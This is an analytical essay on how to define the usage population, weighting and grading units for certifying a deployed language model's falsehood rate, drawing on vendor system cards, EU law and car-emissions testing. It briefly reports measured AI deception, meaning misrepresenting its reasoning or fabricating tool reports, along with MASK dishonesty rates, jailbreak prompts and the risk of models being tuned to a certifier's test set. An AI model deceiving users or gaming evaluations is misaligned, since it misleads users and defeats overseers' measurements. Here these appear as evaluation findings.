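# Defining the target usage population for certifying a deployed language model

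## What a certified falsehood rate claims

A language model's falsehood rate is the share of its output, counted in claims, answers or whole conversations, that is false under a stated grading rule. The rate is certified when an outside body, rather than the developer, has sampled the model's output, graded it and vouched for the result, so that a buyer, a regulator or an ordinary user can rely on the figure without repeating the work.

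Nobody can tell whether a certified falsehood rate is right until the certificate identifies the usage it covers. Suppose a developer offers one model through a public chat app, through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers), and through other companies' products, such as a bank's help desk. A certified rate of "2% false" could mean 2% of the answers in the chat app, 2% of all answers on all routes, or 2% of what the bank's customers read. The model is the same in each case, but the requests differ, as do the tools and documents available to it. For example, the model can look up yesterday's election result if it has web search, but otherwise must rely on its training and whatever the request contains.

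The falsehood rate for the same output also depends on whether one counts claims, answers or conversations. Suppose 2% of answers contain a falsehood, each of these contains exactly one, and every answer makes ten claims. Then 0.2% of claims are false. If each conversation has five answers and errors occur independently, about 9.6% of conversations contain at least one falsehood.

### The Truthful AI proposal

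In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made a detailed early proposal for certificates of truthfulness. They argued that the laws that restrain human lying fit AI badly because many of them require an intention to deceive. They preferred to judge a system by what it stated, regardless of what it "believed" or what harm followed.

Their standard is that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, and then whether the system should have recognised this. For the second step, they could compare the system with others that serve a similar purpose. In one of the paper's examples, a sales system states that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, but they block only the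 UVB part. If almost all comparable systems would have given a more accurate answer, or said that they did not know, the statement was negligent.

This choice of grading rule changes the rate, and may change it by different amounts in different products. If a model without search gives a wrong answer about yesterday's election, the error might not be counted, since the test allows for the information the system had. But it might still be counted, because Evans and colleagues add that a developer or owner who should reasonably have supplied the information should plausibly bear the responsibility. The rate of negligent falsehoods can therefore be lower than the rate of plain falsehoods for the same answers, so a certificate has to state which rule was used.

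Under the proposal, certification bodies would evaluate a system before deployment and certify it only if it met the standard. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements after deployment. The proposal also suggests, as a possible complement, organisations that probe deployed systems for falsehoods and publish what they find, much as consumer protection bodies do with other products.

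Evans and colleagues consider two main measures for a whole system: how often it states negligent falsehoods on average, over "some distribution of inputs", and how bad its falsehoods get in the worst case. A certified falsehood rate is an average measure. They note that the average could be taken per claim, per word, per question or per conversation, and that a system could improve its per-claim rate by padding its answers with obvious truths. They would also like a finer measure than a count, if evaluators can score each claim's accuracy between 0 and 1. Each claim could contribute (1 − accuracy)^a to the total, where a larger exponent a puts more weight on flagrant falsehoods. With a = 1, two claims of accuracy 0.5 weigh as much as one completely false claim; with a = 3, it takes eight.

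Measuring an average falsehood rate raises two practical problems. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, evaluators need at least thousands of inputs, so they need some automation. The harder problem is making the test inputs resemble real use. Hired testers would have to behave just like ordinary users, which the authors think is feasible for highly structured tasks such as customer service but difficult for general conversation. They suggest searching the first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, where users consent, and reusing conversations with an older model when the update is minor.

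A certificate issued before release is thus partly a forecast of how people will use the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American proposals, lists forecasting use across different deployments as an open problem in outside assessment.

Evans and colleagues allow that standards could be stricter for legal information than for television recommendations, and that a mandatory standard could apply to an app store, an industry or a country. To help users know that they are using the system the certifier examined, they suggest occasional audits, with developers losing the certificate if they deployed something else. But when they discuss average rates, they assume that the distribution of inputs is given. They do not explain how to construct it when one model serves an app, an API and many companies' products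 in dozens of languages, or how much each of these should count.

### Population, frame and usage mix

Most of the terms used here come from survey statistics. The target usage population is all the use that the certified rate describes, for instance every answer the model gave on every route between July and September. The sampling frame is the set of records an assessor can sample from. It may leave out part of the target usage population because the developer did not log some use or has no right to share some of the logs.

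A surface is a way for people or programs to reach the model, such as a chat app, a developer API or another company's product. An operator is a company, such as the bank with the help desk, that builds its own product on the model and sets the instructions, tools and documents. A segment is a part of the population defined by surface, language, market or subject. The usage mix is each segment's share of total use.

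If the segments do not overlap and together cover the population, the overall rate is a weighted average:

R = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the falsehood rate in segment i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. When each weight is the segment's share of answers, R is the share of all answers that are false. The weights could instead reflect the harm a falsehood would do, for example, and the formula does not determine which weights to use.

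The following invented example has four segments. The unit counted is the answer, and an answer is false if it contains at least one falsehood under the grading rule.

| Segment | Share of answers (w) | Falsehood rate (p) | False answers in every million overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English consumer chat | 55% | 2% | 11,000 |
| Consumer chat in other languages | 20% | 5% | 10,000 |
| API without search | 20% | 8% | 16,000 |
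| Enterprise operators | 5% | 1% | 500 |
| All traffic | 100% | 3.75% | 37,500 |

From this one set of facts an assessor could truthfully certify any of five figures.

| Certified rate | What it describes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | English consumer chat | the rate of that segment |
| 2.8% | All consumer chat | (0.55 × 2% + 0.20 × 5%) ÷ 0.75 |
| 3.75% | All traffic | 0.55 × 2% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.20 × 8% + 0.05 × 1% |
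| 4% | The plain average of the four segments | (2% + 5% + 8% + 1%) ÷ 4 |
| 8% | The worst segment, the API without search | the highest of the four rates |

The rows all use the same grader verdicts and differ only in how they weight the segments. The figure for all consumer chat weights the two chat segments by their relative sizes and gives the others zero weight. The plain average gives every segment a weight of one quarter, so enterprise use, with a twentieth of the answers, counts as much as English chat, with more than half. The resulting 4% fairly describes the average segment, but it is not the falsehood rate of any traffic the developer actually has.

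Because the weights add up to 1, R always lies between the lowest and highest segment rates. In the example, that range is 1% to 8%, and a developer who chose the population after seeing the results could advertise the 1% rate of its enterprise operators. The choice between English chat and the API changes the figure by six points. Sampling error is much smaller. With a simple random sample of 5,000 answers from all traffic, the 95% confidence interval around the 3.75% would extend about half a percentage point either way.

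The people who read the certificate bear the consequences. Someone who chats with the model in Portuguese may see "2% false" and assume it applies to all chat, but the rate for chat in languages other than English is 5%. A programmer who assumes the same figure covers the API is off by a factor of four.

A gap between the sampling frame and the population can do similar damage, even when nobody chose it. Suppose the developer has usable logs for consumer chat but none for the API or the enterprise operators. The assessor samples the chat logs, finds a falsehood rate of 2.8%, and certifies that rate for all traffic. The error equals the share of use missing from the frame multiplied by the difference between the missing rate and the observed one. Here a quarter of the answers are missing and their combined rate is 6.6%, so the error is 0.25 × (6.6% − 2.8%) = 0.95 percentage points, and the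 true rate is 3.75%. A larger sample of chat logs would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not reduce this error. The assessor can either extend the frame or narrow the claim to consumer chat.

An outsider could check a claim such as "Between July and September, 3.75% of the model's answers across all surfaces and languages were false under the named grading rule, with each segment weighted by its share of answers."

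### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, we know of no organization that certifies a falsehood rate for a deployed language model. Our evidence is mostly American and British, so we may have missed a national scheme elsewhere. Laboratories publish error rates from tests of their own models, but these self-reported rates are not certificates.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies is growing, but mostly for purposes other than estimating falsehood rates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor could assess safety controls well without estimating how often the model's answers are false.

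*A benchmark for AI to build trust*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a public, auditable benchmark for independently evaluating what leading models produce. The first report in the series is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The benchmark resembles the consumer-protection role in the 2021 proposal. It is an outside measurement and does not certify the models.

The commercial service closest to a falsehood certificate is probably the *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* from BSI, the British standards company. BSI offers independent tests of a customer's adapted language model against "defined, measurable criteria", and lists accuracy among the qualities organisations need evidence of. Its description of the service contains no falsehood rate and no rule for sampling use. BSI also awards a Mark of Trust for AI performance. According to BSI's *iVolution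 is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026), the service behind that mark verifies that a firm has accurately reported its metrics for robustness, bias and classification, and one for image-style segmentation tasks.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision), leads to a certificate. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm authorised to assess against the standard, describes a process that begins by choosing which agents to assess, usually the riskiest, and takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The tests cover hallucinations (a model's confident inventions), data leaks and unsafe use of tools. The assessment finds whether the deployment conforms to the standard, and Schellman mentions no certified rate. Schellman contrasts AIUC-1 with ISO 42001, an international standard under which an organisation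 shows that it manages AI responsibly across the institution. An ISO 42001 certificate would therefore be little evidence about the answers of any one product.

AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, explains its focus on deployments in its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under proper control. It counts prompts, retrieval sources, tools and permissions as part of the system under assessment, and includes a change in geography or customer population among the changes that should prompt a new assessment. AIUC has a commercial interest in certificates for individual deployments and was writing about control of financial agents, but its argument applies fairly directly to falsehoods. In the invented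 example, the same model is wrong in 1% of answers for enterprise operators and 8% through the bare API.

In academic work, *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, also takes the application as its unit. The population is comparatively easy to define for a single application, since one operator's product has one set of instructions and a fairly narrow range of requests. A developer who wants one figure for a model on every surface has to decide which segments to include and how to weight each one.

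## What populations today's published rates describe

The same model can have very different published falsehood rates because each rate describes a different set of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document released with GPT-5, reports tests of the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. Without web access, the model answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly on SimpleQA, which OpenAI describes as four thousand fact-seeking questions with short answers. When the model could browse the web, OpenAI found errors in no more than 1% of its claims on LongFact and FActScore, two public tests that ask for longer answers about people, objects and concepts.

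A language model wrote the LongFact questions, and the FActScore prompts all ask for biographies of notable people, so neither figure is the rate at which GPT-5 misinformed its users. The units also differ, since SimpleQA counts questions and the other two count claims. A model can also lower its SimpleQA error rate by declining to answer. For example, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and left about half unanswered.

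### Samples of ChatGPT use

OpenAI came closer to real use by running GPT-5, with browsing on, on prompts that it called representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked the factual claims in each answer. The claim-level error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than that of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. People who independently judged the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

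This sample covers only ChatGPT, one of the surfaces that GPT-5 serves. OpenAI notes in the same passage that ChatGPT browses by default and that many API queries do not browse. But its only tests without browsing used the public question sets, so its hallucination results include no sample of API traffic. In the invented four-segment example, omitting API traffic would leave out the segment with the 8% falsehood rate.

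Even for ChatGPT, the results describe individual models rather than the service. A router sent each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, and smaller versions took over when users reached their limits. OpenAI reported the fast and reasoning models separately. A rate for the answers people received would have to weight each model's rate by the share of requests the router sent it, and those requests probably differ in difficulty between models. OpenAI also did not state the sample's size, dates or mix of languages, so outsiders cannot check whether it was representative.

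OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, kept the representative ChatGPT prompts and added a breakdown by subject. A classifier picked out prompts in five domains: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events and news. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five.

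The figure of less than 1% for GPT-5.2 covers only the Thinking model, with browsing, on five subjects that OpenAI chose. OpenAI did not say how much of ChatGPT's use those subjects make up, so the figure can't be read as GPT-5.2's overall error rate. It is probably the share of claims that are false, since OpenAI had defined the hallucination rate that way in August. The share of answers containing a falsehood could therefore be well above 1%.

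The GPT-5.2 card also has a rate from live traffic. OpenAI ran automated monitors over large samples from pre-release A/B tests, in which some users receive the new model, and found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time. Real users sent the requests, so nobody had to forecast how people would use the model. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. That includes fabricated facts and false reports about tools but not honest mistakes, so the 1.6% is not a falsehood rate either.

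### The switch to flagged conversations

OpenAI changed its main hallucination test between December 2025 and March 2026. For the 3 March launch described in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it used two new test sets. One covered higher-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The other contained de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI described these conversations as "especially hallucination-prone".

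Two days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) without a section on hallucinations and reported results on flagged prompts in the product announcement instead. The flagged conversations first appeared in a system card in April, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). They are also the hallucination test in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September. In the July card, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeats the specific error that the user had flagged.

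| Date | Model | Requests tested | Result as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Representative ChatGPT prompts; public question sets | Claim-level error rate 65% below o3's on the representative prompts (reasoning model) |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, updated | SimpleQA only | Accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Representative ChatGPT prompts, with five subjects separated | Below 1% in each subject with browsing |
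| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Higher-stakes subjects; flagged conversations | On flagged conversations, 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web use and 9.6% fewer without |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Flagged conversations | Claims 33% less likely to be false and answers 18% less likely to contain an error than GPT-5.2's |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Flagged conversations | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; answers contain an error 3% less often |
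| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged conversations | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5; repeats flagged errors significantly less often |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Flagged conversations | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol; significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors |

OpenAI says the flagged conversations do not show how often its models err in ordinary use. In the GPT-5.5 card, it calls them "not a representative slice of all production traffic". In the Astra card, it says it expects the error rates on this set to be much higher than the true rates in production.

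OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's claims as 23% more likely to be correct, which is possible only if at most about 81% of the earlier model's claims were correct. Either the flagged conversations are difficult enough to cause that many errors, or OpenAI meant that 23% fewer claims were false. The improvement per answer was much smaller because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims in each one.

OpenAI says it uses flagged cases to focus on errors that harm the user experience. Hard sets also reduce the number of graded answers needed to compare models. Suppose an older model errs in 0.5% of its answers to ordinary prompts and its successor in 0.4%. An assessor needs about 70,000 graded answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the same one-fifth improvement appears on a hard set as a fall from 30% to 24%, the assessor needs only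 about 860 answers from each. A developer choosing between two versions may reasonably prefer the hard set, but a certifier needs ordinary prompts to estimate a population rate.

OpenAI still samples ordinary ChatGPT traffic for other purposes. For GPT-5.6, it sampled past text conversations uniformly from users who allow this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the final answer, and forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. It did not present a general rate of factual error from the same sample. The nearest category is "fabricated facts", and OpenAI described its rate as very low and its grader as less precise. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations had caused false positives in this category. A certifier working from de-identified logs could have the same problem.

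### Why past failures favor a newer model

A conversation enters the flagged set because an older model apparently made an error in it. This gives a newer model an advantage when the two are compared on that set, even if they are equally accurate overall.

To see why, suppose two models each err in 2% of a million answers, but partly on different prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Older model's error rate | Newer model's error rate | Older model's errors |
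|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder for the older model | 10,000 | 80% | 20% | 8,000 |
| Harder for the newer model | 10,000 | 20% | 80% | 2,000 |
| Hard for both | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Easy for both | 970,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All prompts | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2% | 20,000 |

An assessor collects the 20,000 prompts that the older model got wrong and runs both models on them again. This time the older model gets 84% of them wrong and the newer one 66%. The newer model seems to make 21% fewer errors, although the two models have the same error rate across all prompts. If the assessor had collected the newer model's failures instead, the older model would have looked better by the same margin.

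More generally, let a be the older model's chance of error on a given prompt and b the newer model's. Assume that the two models have the same average error rate and the same spread of error rates across prompts, and that every error is equally likely to enter the set. The older model's measured rate then exceeds the newer model's by

E[(a − b)²] ÷ 2E[a]

where E means the average over all prompts. In the example this comes to 0.0072 ÷ 0.04, or 18 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the models have the same chance of error on every prompt, and it grows as their mistakes diverge.

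In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI warns against reading the absolute rates as production rates but does not mention any bias in the comparison between models.

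The size of that bias is hard to judge because OpenAI does not say which prior models produced the flagged conversations. If most came from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra is fairer than my example suggests.

Selection probably affects the measure of repeated flagged errors most, since a model is presumably more likely to repeat its own old mistake than to make another model's. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than GPT-5.5 on that measure but only slightly better on errors of any kind. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would real progress on known errors.

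Selected prompts can also understate progress. On A/B-test traffic, OpenAI found that deception fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, a drop of 79%. On a harder set based on traffic that had previously elicited deception, it fell from 11.8% to 5.4%, a drop of 54%, possibly because that set concentrates cases that are difficult for every model. An assessor therefore cannot estimate the rate in ordinary use by multiplying the rate on selected failures by a standard factor.

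Counting the flags does not give a population rate either. Suppose users correctly flag 1,000 false answers out of a million. If they flag 5% of the falsehoods they receive, 2% of all answers are false, but if they flag only 1%, the figure is 10%. To estimate the flagging rate, the assessor would need to check a sample of answers that nobody flagged. Users are also likely to flag plausible falsehoods least often, since many of them ask questions whose answers they do not know.

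### What the Grok rates cover

xAI took its sample from ordinary traffic but restricted it to one kind of request. The launch announcement, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes a stratified sample of real information-seeking queries, answered by the non-reasoning version of the model with web search. VentureBeat reported that the hallucination rate on this version fell from 12.09% with Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% with Grok 4.1. On FActScore, with its 500 biography questions, the rate fell from 9.89% to 2.97%.

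The 4.22% rate comes fairly close to describing a defined segment, people looking for information in Grok's fast mode with search. It does not cover the reasoning mode, or requests for code, fiction or advice that xAI did not classify as information-seeking.

In a stratified sample, the assessor divides the population into groups and samples from each. This is a sound way to represent small groups if the assessor weights each group's result by its share of use. xAI did not name the groups or describe the weights. If it sampled the groups equally and did not reweight, its result is more like the plain average in the four-segment example (4%) than the rate for all traffic (3.75%).

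The averaging method also affects the rate. xAI computed the percentage of wrong claims in each answer and then averaged those percentages over all answers, which it calls a macro-average. This gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. If one answer has one wrong claim out of two and another has one out of twenty, the macro-average is 27.5%, although only 2 of the 22 claims, or 9.1%, are wrong. The 4.22% is therefore not the share of Grok's claims that were false or the share of its answers that contained a false claim.

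xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on the same day, does not include the figure. It reports a "dishonesty rate" of 46% for the non-reasoning version, but that rate comes from MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a scenario gives it a reason to lie. The rate indicates how the model behaves under that pressure and has little bearing on how often an ordinary answer is wrong.

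The Decoder later reported a 78% "non-hallucination rate" for Grok 4.20 on AA-Omniscience, a test of how often a model invents an answer when it could admit that it does not know. The rate describes only what the model does when it lacks the answer, so it does not mean that 22% of Grok's answers are false.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) returns to information-seeking queries and reports a hallucination rate of 1.7%. The test is an internal benchmark, and xAI does not say whether the queries came from users. xAI ran Grok 4.6 in Grok Build, its coding agent. The model was then available through the API, coding tools and office add-ins, but not yet in the consumer apps.

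The queries, the tools and possibly the unit changed between the two tests, so the move from 4.22% to 1.7% is not evidence of a trend. On the same benchmark in the August test, the older Grok 4.5 scored 0.98%, so the newer model did worse.

### The AI Overviews dispute

During an April 2026 dispute over Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, press reports applied a benchmark error rate to a population it does not describe. For The New York Times, the AI company Oumi had run 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google and found 85% of the summaries correct in a first round and 91% in a later one. The press reports then multiplied the remaining error rate by the trillions of searches Google handles and arrived at enormous numbers of false answers.

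Oumi's result is precise for the questions it used. At 91% correct, about 389 of the 4,326 answers were wrong, and ordinary sampling error would be less than one percentage point either way. The error rate on these questions fell from 15% to 9% between the two rounds, a reduction of two fifths.

The multiplication needs quantities that the test did not measure. The number of false AI Overviews is

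N × s × p

where N is the number of searches, s is the share of searches that show an AI Overview, and p is the share of those overviews that are false. The press calculation in effect set s to 1 and p to 9%, which gives 90 billion false answers for every trillion searches. But a search that shows no overview cannot produce a false one. If, say, overviews appeared on 20% of searches and 2% of them were false, the total would be 4 billion per trillion. With 50% and 15%, it would be 75 billion. These values are invented, but nothing in Oumi's test could tell us which pair is closer to the truth.

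The 9% is also an average that weights every SimpleQA question equally. In real use, some queries are repeated millions of times, and many searches have no short factual answer, such as those for a particular website, a product or a comparison of treatments. The error rate across all AI Overviews could be far below 9% if they handle common queries well, or higher if they do badly on questions that require judgment or information from several sources.

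Google answered that the test did not reflect what people really search for. That is a good reason not to multiply 9% by the total number of searches, but it does not show that the true rate is lower, and Google gave no rate for real searches. Outsiders can choose better questions, but they would need Google's records to draw a random sample of the overviews that people saw. Google could draw one, have an outside body grade it, and publish the result with the period, languages and countries it covers.

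## Which requests count: intended, observed and foreseeable use

Google assumes that a falsehood rate should describe how people actually use a model when it complains that SimpleQA does not reflect real searches. An assessor could instead count the uses the developer says the model is for, or the uses one could reasonably expect.

Declared use is the easiest to find, because the developer has written it down in instructions, advertising and terms of service. Relying on it is also fair in one respect, since a company that sells a coding assistant should not lose a certificate over bad cooking advice. But the developer can write the declaration after learning where the model fails. In the invented example, it could declare that the API without search is not meant for factual questions. Counting only the other three segments would lower the measured falsehood rate from 3.75% to 2.7% without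 improving the model, and programmers who kept asking it questions would still get false answers 8% of the time.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were excluding high-risk uses from their acceptable-use policies to limit their exposure to regulation.

Observed use comes from logs, so it includes uses that nobody planned, and the developer cannot exclude failures by defining the intended use narrowly. But the logs also record people playing with the model, testing it and trying to make it misbehave, and a new product has no logs. Users stop asking questions that a model answers badly, or leave, so the model can look better without improving.

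Foreseeable use can cover these gaps. If a developer sells a chat app as a writing aid, an assessor can still include medical questions because people will predictably ask them. But someone has to judge which uses are predictable, and the resulting list doesn't include each use's share of requests, which is needed to weight them.

For a model already in use, it is probably best to take the population and each use's share of it from observed use, and to let the developer exclude a use only if people could not reasonably be expected to rely on the model for it. A certificate issued before release should label its rate as a forecast.

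### What the law requires

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's AI Act site, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The article also defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider that narrows the purpose also narrows what counts as performance.

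"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that this definition leaves open whose intention counts. The definition of intended purpose refers to the provider's intention, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model is a provider too. A question about football is therefore outside the purpose of a bank's help desk but within the purpose of the general model it runs on. A certificate for the model should cover that question, though one for the help desk could reasonably exclude it.

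For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, the Act uses all three kinds of evidence, but for different tasks:

- Under *Article 10*, training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires.
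- Under *Article 15*, the provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.
- Under *Article 9*, the provider must evaluate risks in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and then any further risks that appear in data collected after release.

A company selling a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal could not rely on a test that used the CVs of American programmers. It would have to consider attempts by applicants to trick the tool as a risk, but would not have to include them in its accuracy figure.

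These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The new date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

The rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require much less. Under Annex XII, a developer must tell companies that build on its model what the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses are. The developer does not have to measure an error rate on a representative sample of use.

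The duties for high-risk systems can still apply to a general chatbot. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, and may take on a provider's obligations if that use is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place more responsibility on the original provider. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose is "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Under both views, a customer who ignores a provider's consistent exclusion can become the provider in law.

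The guidelines are a draft and would not bind anyone even when final, but their test would still suit a certifier. In the invented example, the developer could exclude factual questions sent to the API from the population only if its documentation, examples and advertising all discouraged such questions, and one line in the terms of service would not be enough.

American law on medical devices also considers more than the declared use. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, equates intended use with the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can include their claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. Observed use can therefore count against a company that knowingly offers a product for a purpose missing from its label. But if a device is already authorised, the company's knowledge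 that doctors use it for something else does not by itself prove that the company intends that use.

A general-purpose model meets the legal definition of a medical device only if someone intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A developer that advertised its chat app for diagnosing rashes could bring the app under that definition, but the definition would not specify how many questions about rashes an assessor should include in a sample.

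### How a fixed test drifted away from the road

For decades, European regulators certified cars on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed 20-minute laboratory test covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour. Researchers have since measured how far its results departed from real driving. Every car followed the same routine, so buyers could compare models and regulators could compare results across years. A fixed set of questions such as SimpleQA allows the same kinds of comparison between language models.

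The official figures became steadily less realistic. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded official ones by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) cites estimates that official emissions fell by almost 31% over those years, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

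Some of the difference arose because the test rules left manufacturers room to improve their results. The auditors list known ways to get a better figure, including adjusting the tyre pressure, brakes and test weight, and disconnecting the alternator. Volkswagen went further with a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. It admitted installing devices in 11 million diesel vehicles that detected the laboratory test and turned on the emissions controls for it. A developer that knows the certifier's questions could likewise tune its model to them, whether or not it intends to cheat.

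From 2017 the EU phased in a longer and more varied laboratory cycle, and from 2021 it required new cars to have meters that record fuel consumption on the road. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) found that the new cycle had about halved the gap between laboratory and on-road consumption, from around 40% under the old cycle to 21.2% for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021. The 21.2% figure counts every car equally, and weighting the same readings by distance driven gives 18.1%.

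The meter data also had a sampling problem. The Commission's final data covered only 7.2% of the cars registered that year, most of them from a few manufacturers, and the petrol and diesel cars were about 7% heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues later used readings from about 8 million cars and found a gap between test and real-world emissions of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Fuel records that drivers volunteered on a website showed a gap of only 11% to 12%. All three sources show that the new test still understates emissions, but by different amounts.

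Plug-in hybrids did far worse because their official figure depends on an assumed share of electric driving, and drivers charged their cars much less than the test assumed. The European Commission reported that real emissions were 3.5 times the official value for cars registered in 2021, and Díaz and colleagues reported about 5 times for those registered in 2023. A laboratory could measure a hybrid perfectly on petrol and on electricity and still certify a badly wrong average if it weighted the two wrongly. The EU is now revising the assumption.

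The EU added a test of nitrogen oxide emissions on public roads in September 2017. A car carries portable measuring equipment through urban, rural and motorway driving in ordinary traffic. Its emissions must stay under the limit over the whole trip and over the urban part. According to the European Commission Joint Research Centre's brief *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), the road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, to allow for measurement uncertainty. Regulators later cut the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1.

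The road test seems to have worked. When the Joint Research Centre tested 117 cars on the road, most diesels approved before the road test was required emitted far more than their laboratory limit. Some emitted several grams per kilometre against limits of 0.18 or 0.08. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits when driven within the test's conditions.

Those conditions exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might optimise cars for the permitted range and leave emissions high outside it, and suggested testing beyond the range as well.

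A certifier of language models could keep a fixed question set for comparing models and estimate the certified rate from a fresh sample of real use. It should also grade some of the requests that its rules exclude, in case errors are more common there. This will cost more than monitoring fuel use in cars, because a meter records fuel automatically, whereas a person or another model has to grade every sampled answer.

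### Eligibility rules and the denominator

In observed use, many requests are for something other than facts, such as a limerick or a tidier spreadsheet formula. Whether the answers to these requests count can change the falsehood rate more than the model's accuracy does. Suppose an assessor samples 1,000 answers, 300 of them to people seeking facts, and finds 12 false answers, all among those 300. The falsehood rate is 1.2% if all the answers count and 4% if only the 300 do.

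Both figures are correct, but 4% is more useful to someone about to ask a factual question. It also depends less on what other people use the model for. If fact-seeking fell from 30% to 20% of use because more people wrote code, and the model still got 4% of factual questions wrong, the error rate over all answers would drop to 0.8%. xAI's 4.22% for Grok 4.1 was measured only on fact-seeking requests, so it is not comparable with a rate over all answers.

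A certificate that filters for fact-seeking requests needs a rule for each kind of borderline request. The following rules would be workable.

| Kind of request | Does it count? | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and role-play | Only if the answer makes claims that the user would take as true of the real world | Those claims, not the story |
| Attempts to provoke falsehoods | In a separate rate | The same as for other answers |
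| Code | If the answer makes factual statements about the code or its tools | The statements, not whether the program runs |
| Translation | In a separate rate | Whether the translation matches the source, not whether the source is true |
| Questions the model declines | Yes, with the share of declined questions published | Any claim in the refusal, including the reason given |

Role-play needs the most care, because the label "role-play" is too crude to determine which requests count. If a user asks for a scene with a doctor, the doctor's invented diploma is part of the fiction. But if the user then asks the character how much paracetamol a child can take, the answer may be used to dose a real child, so that request should count.

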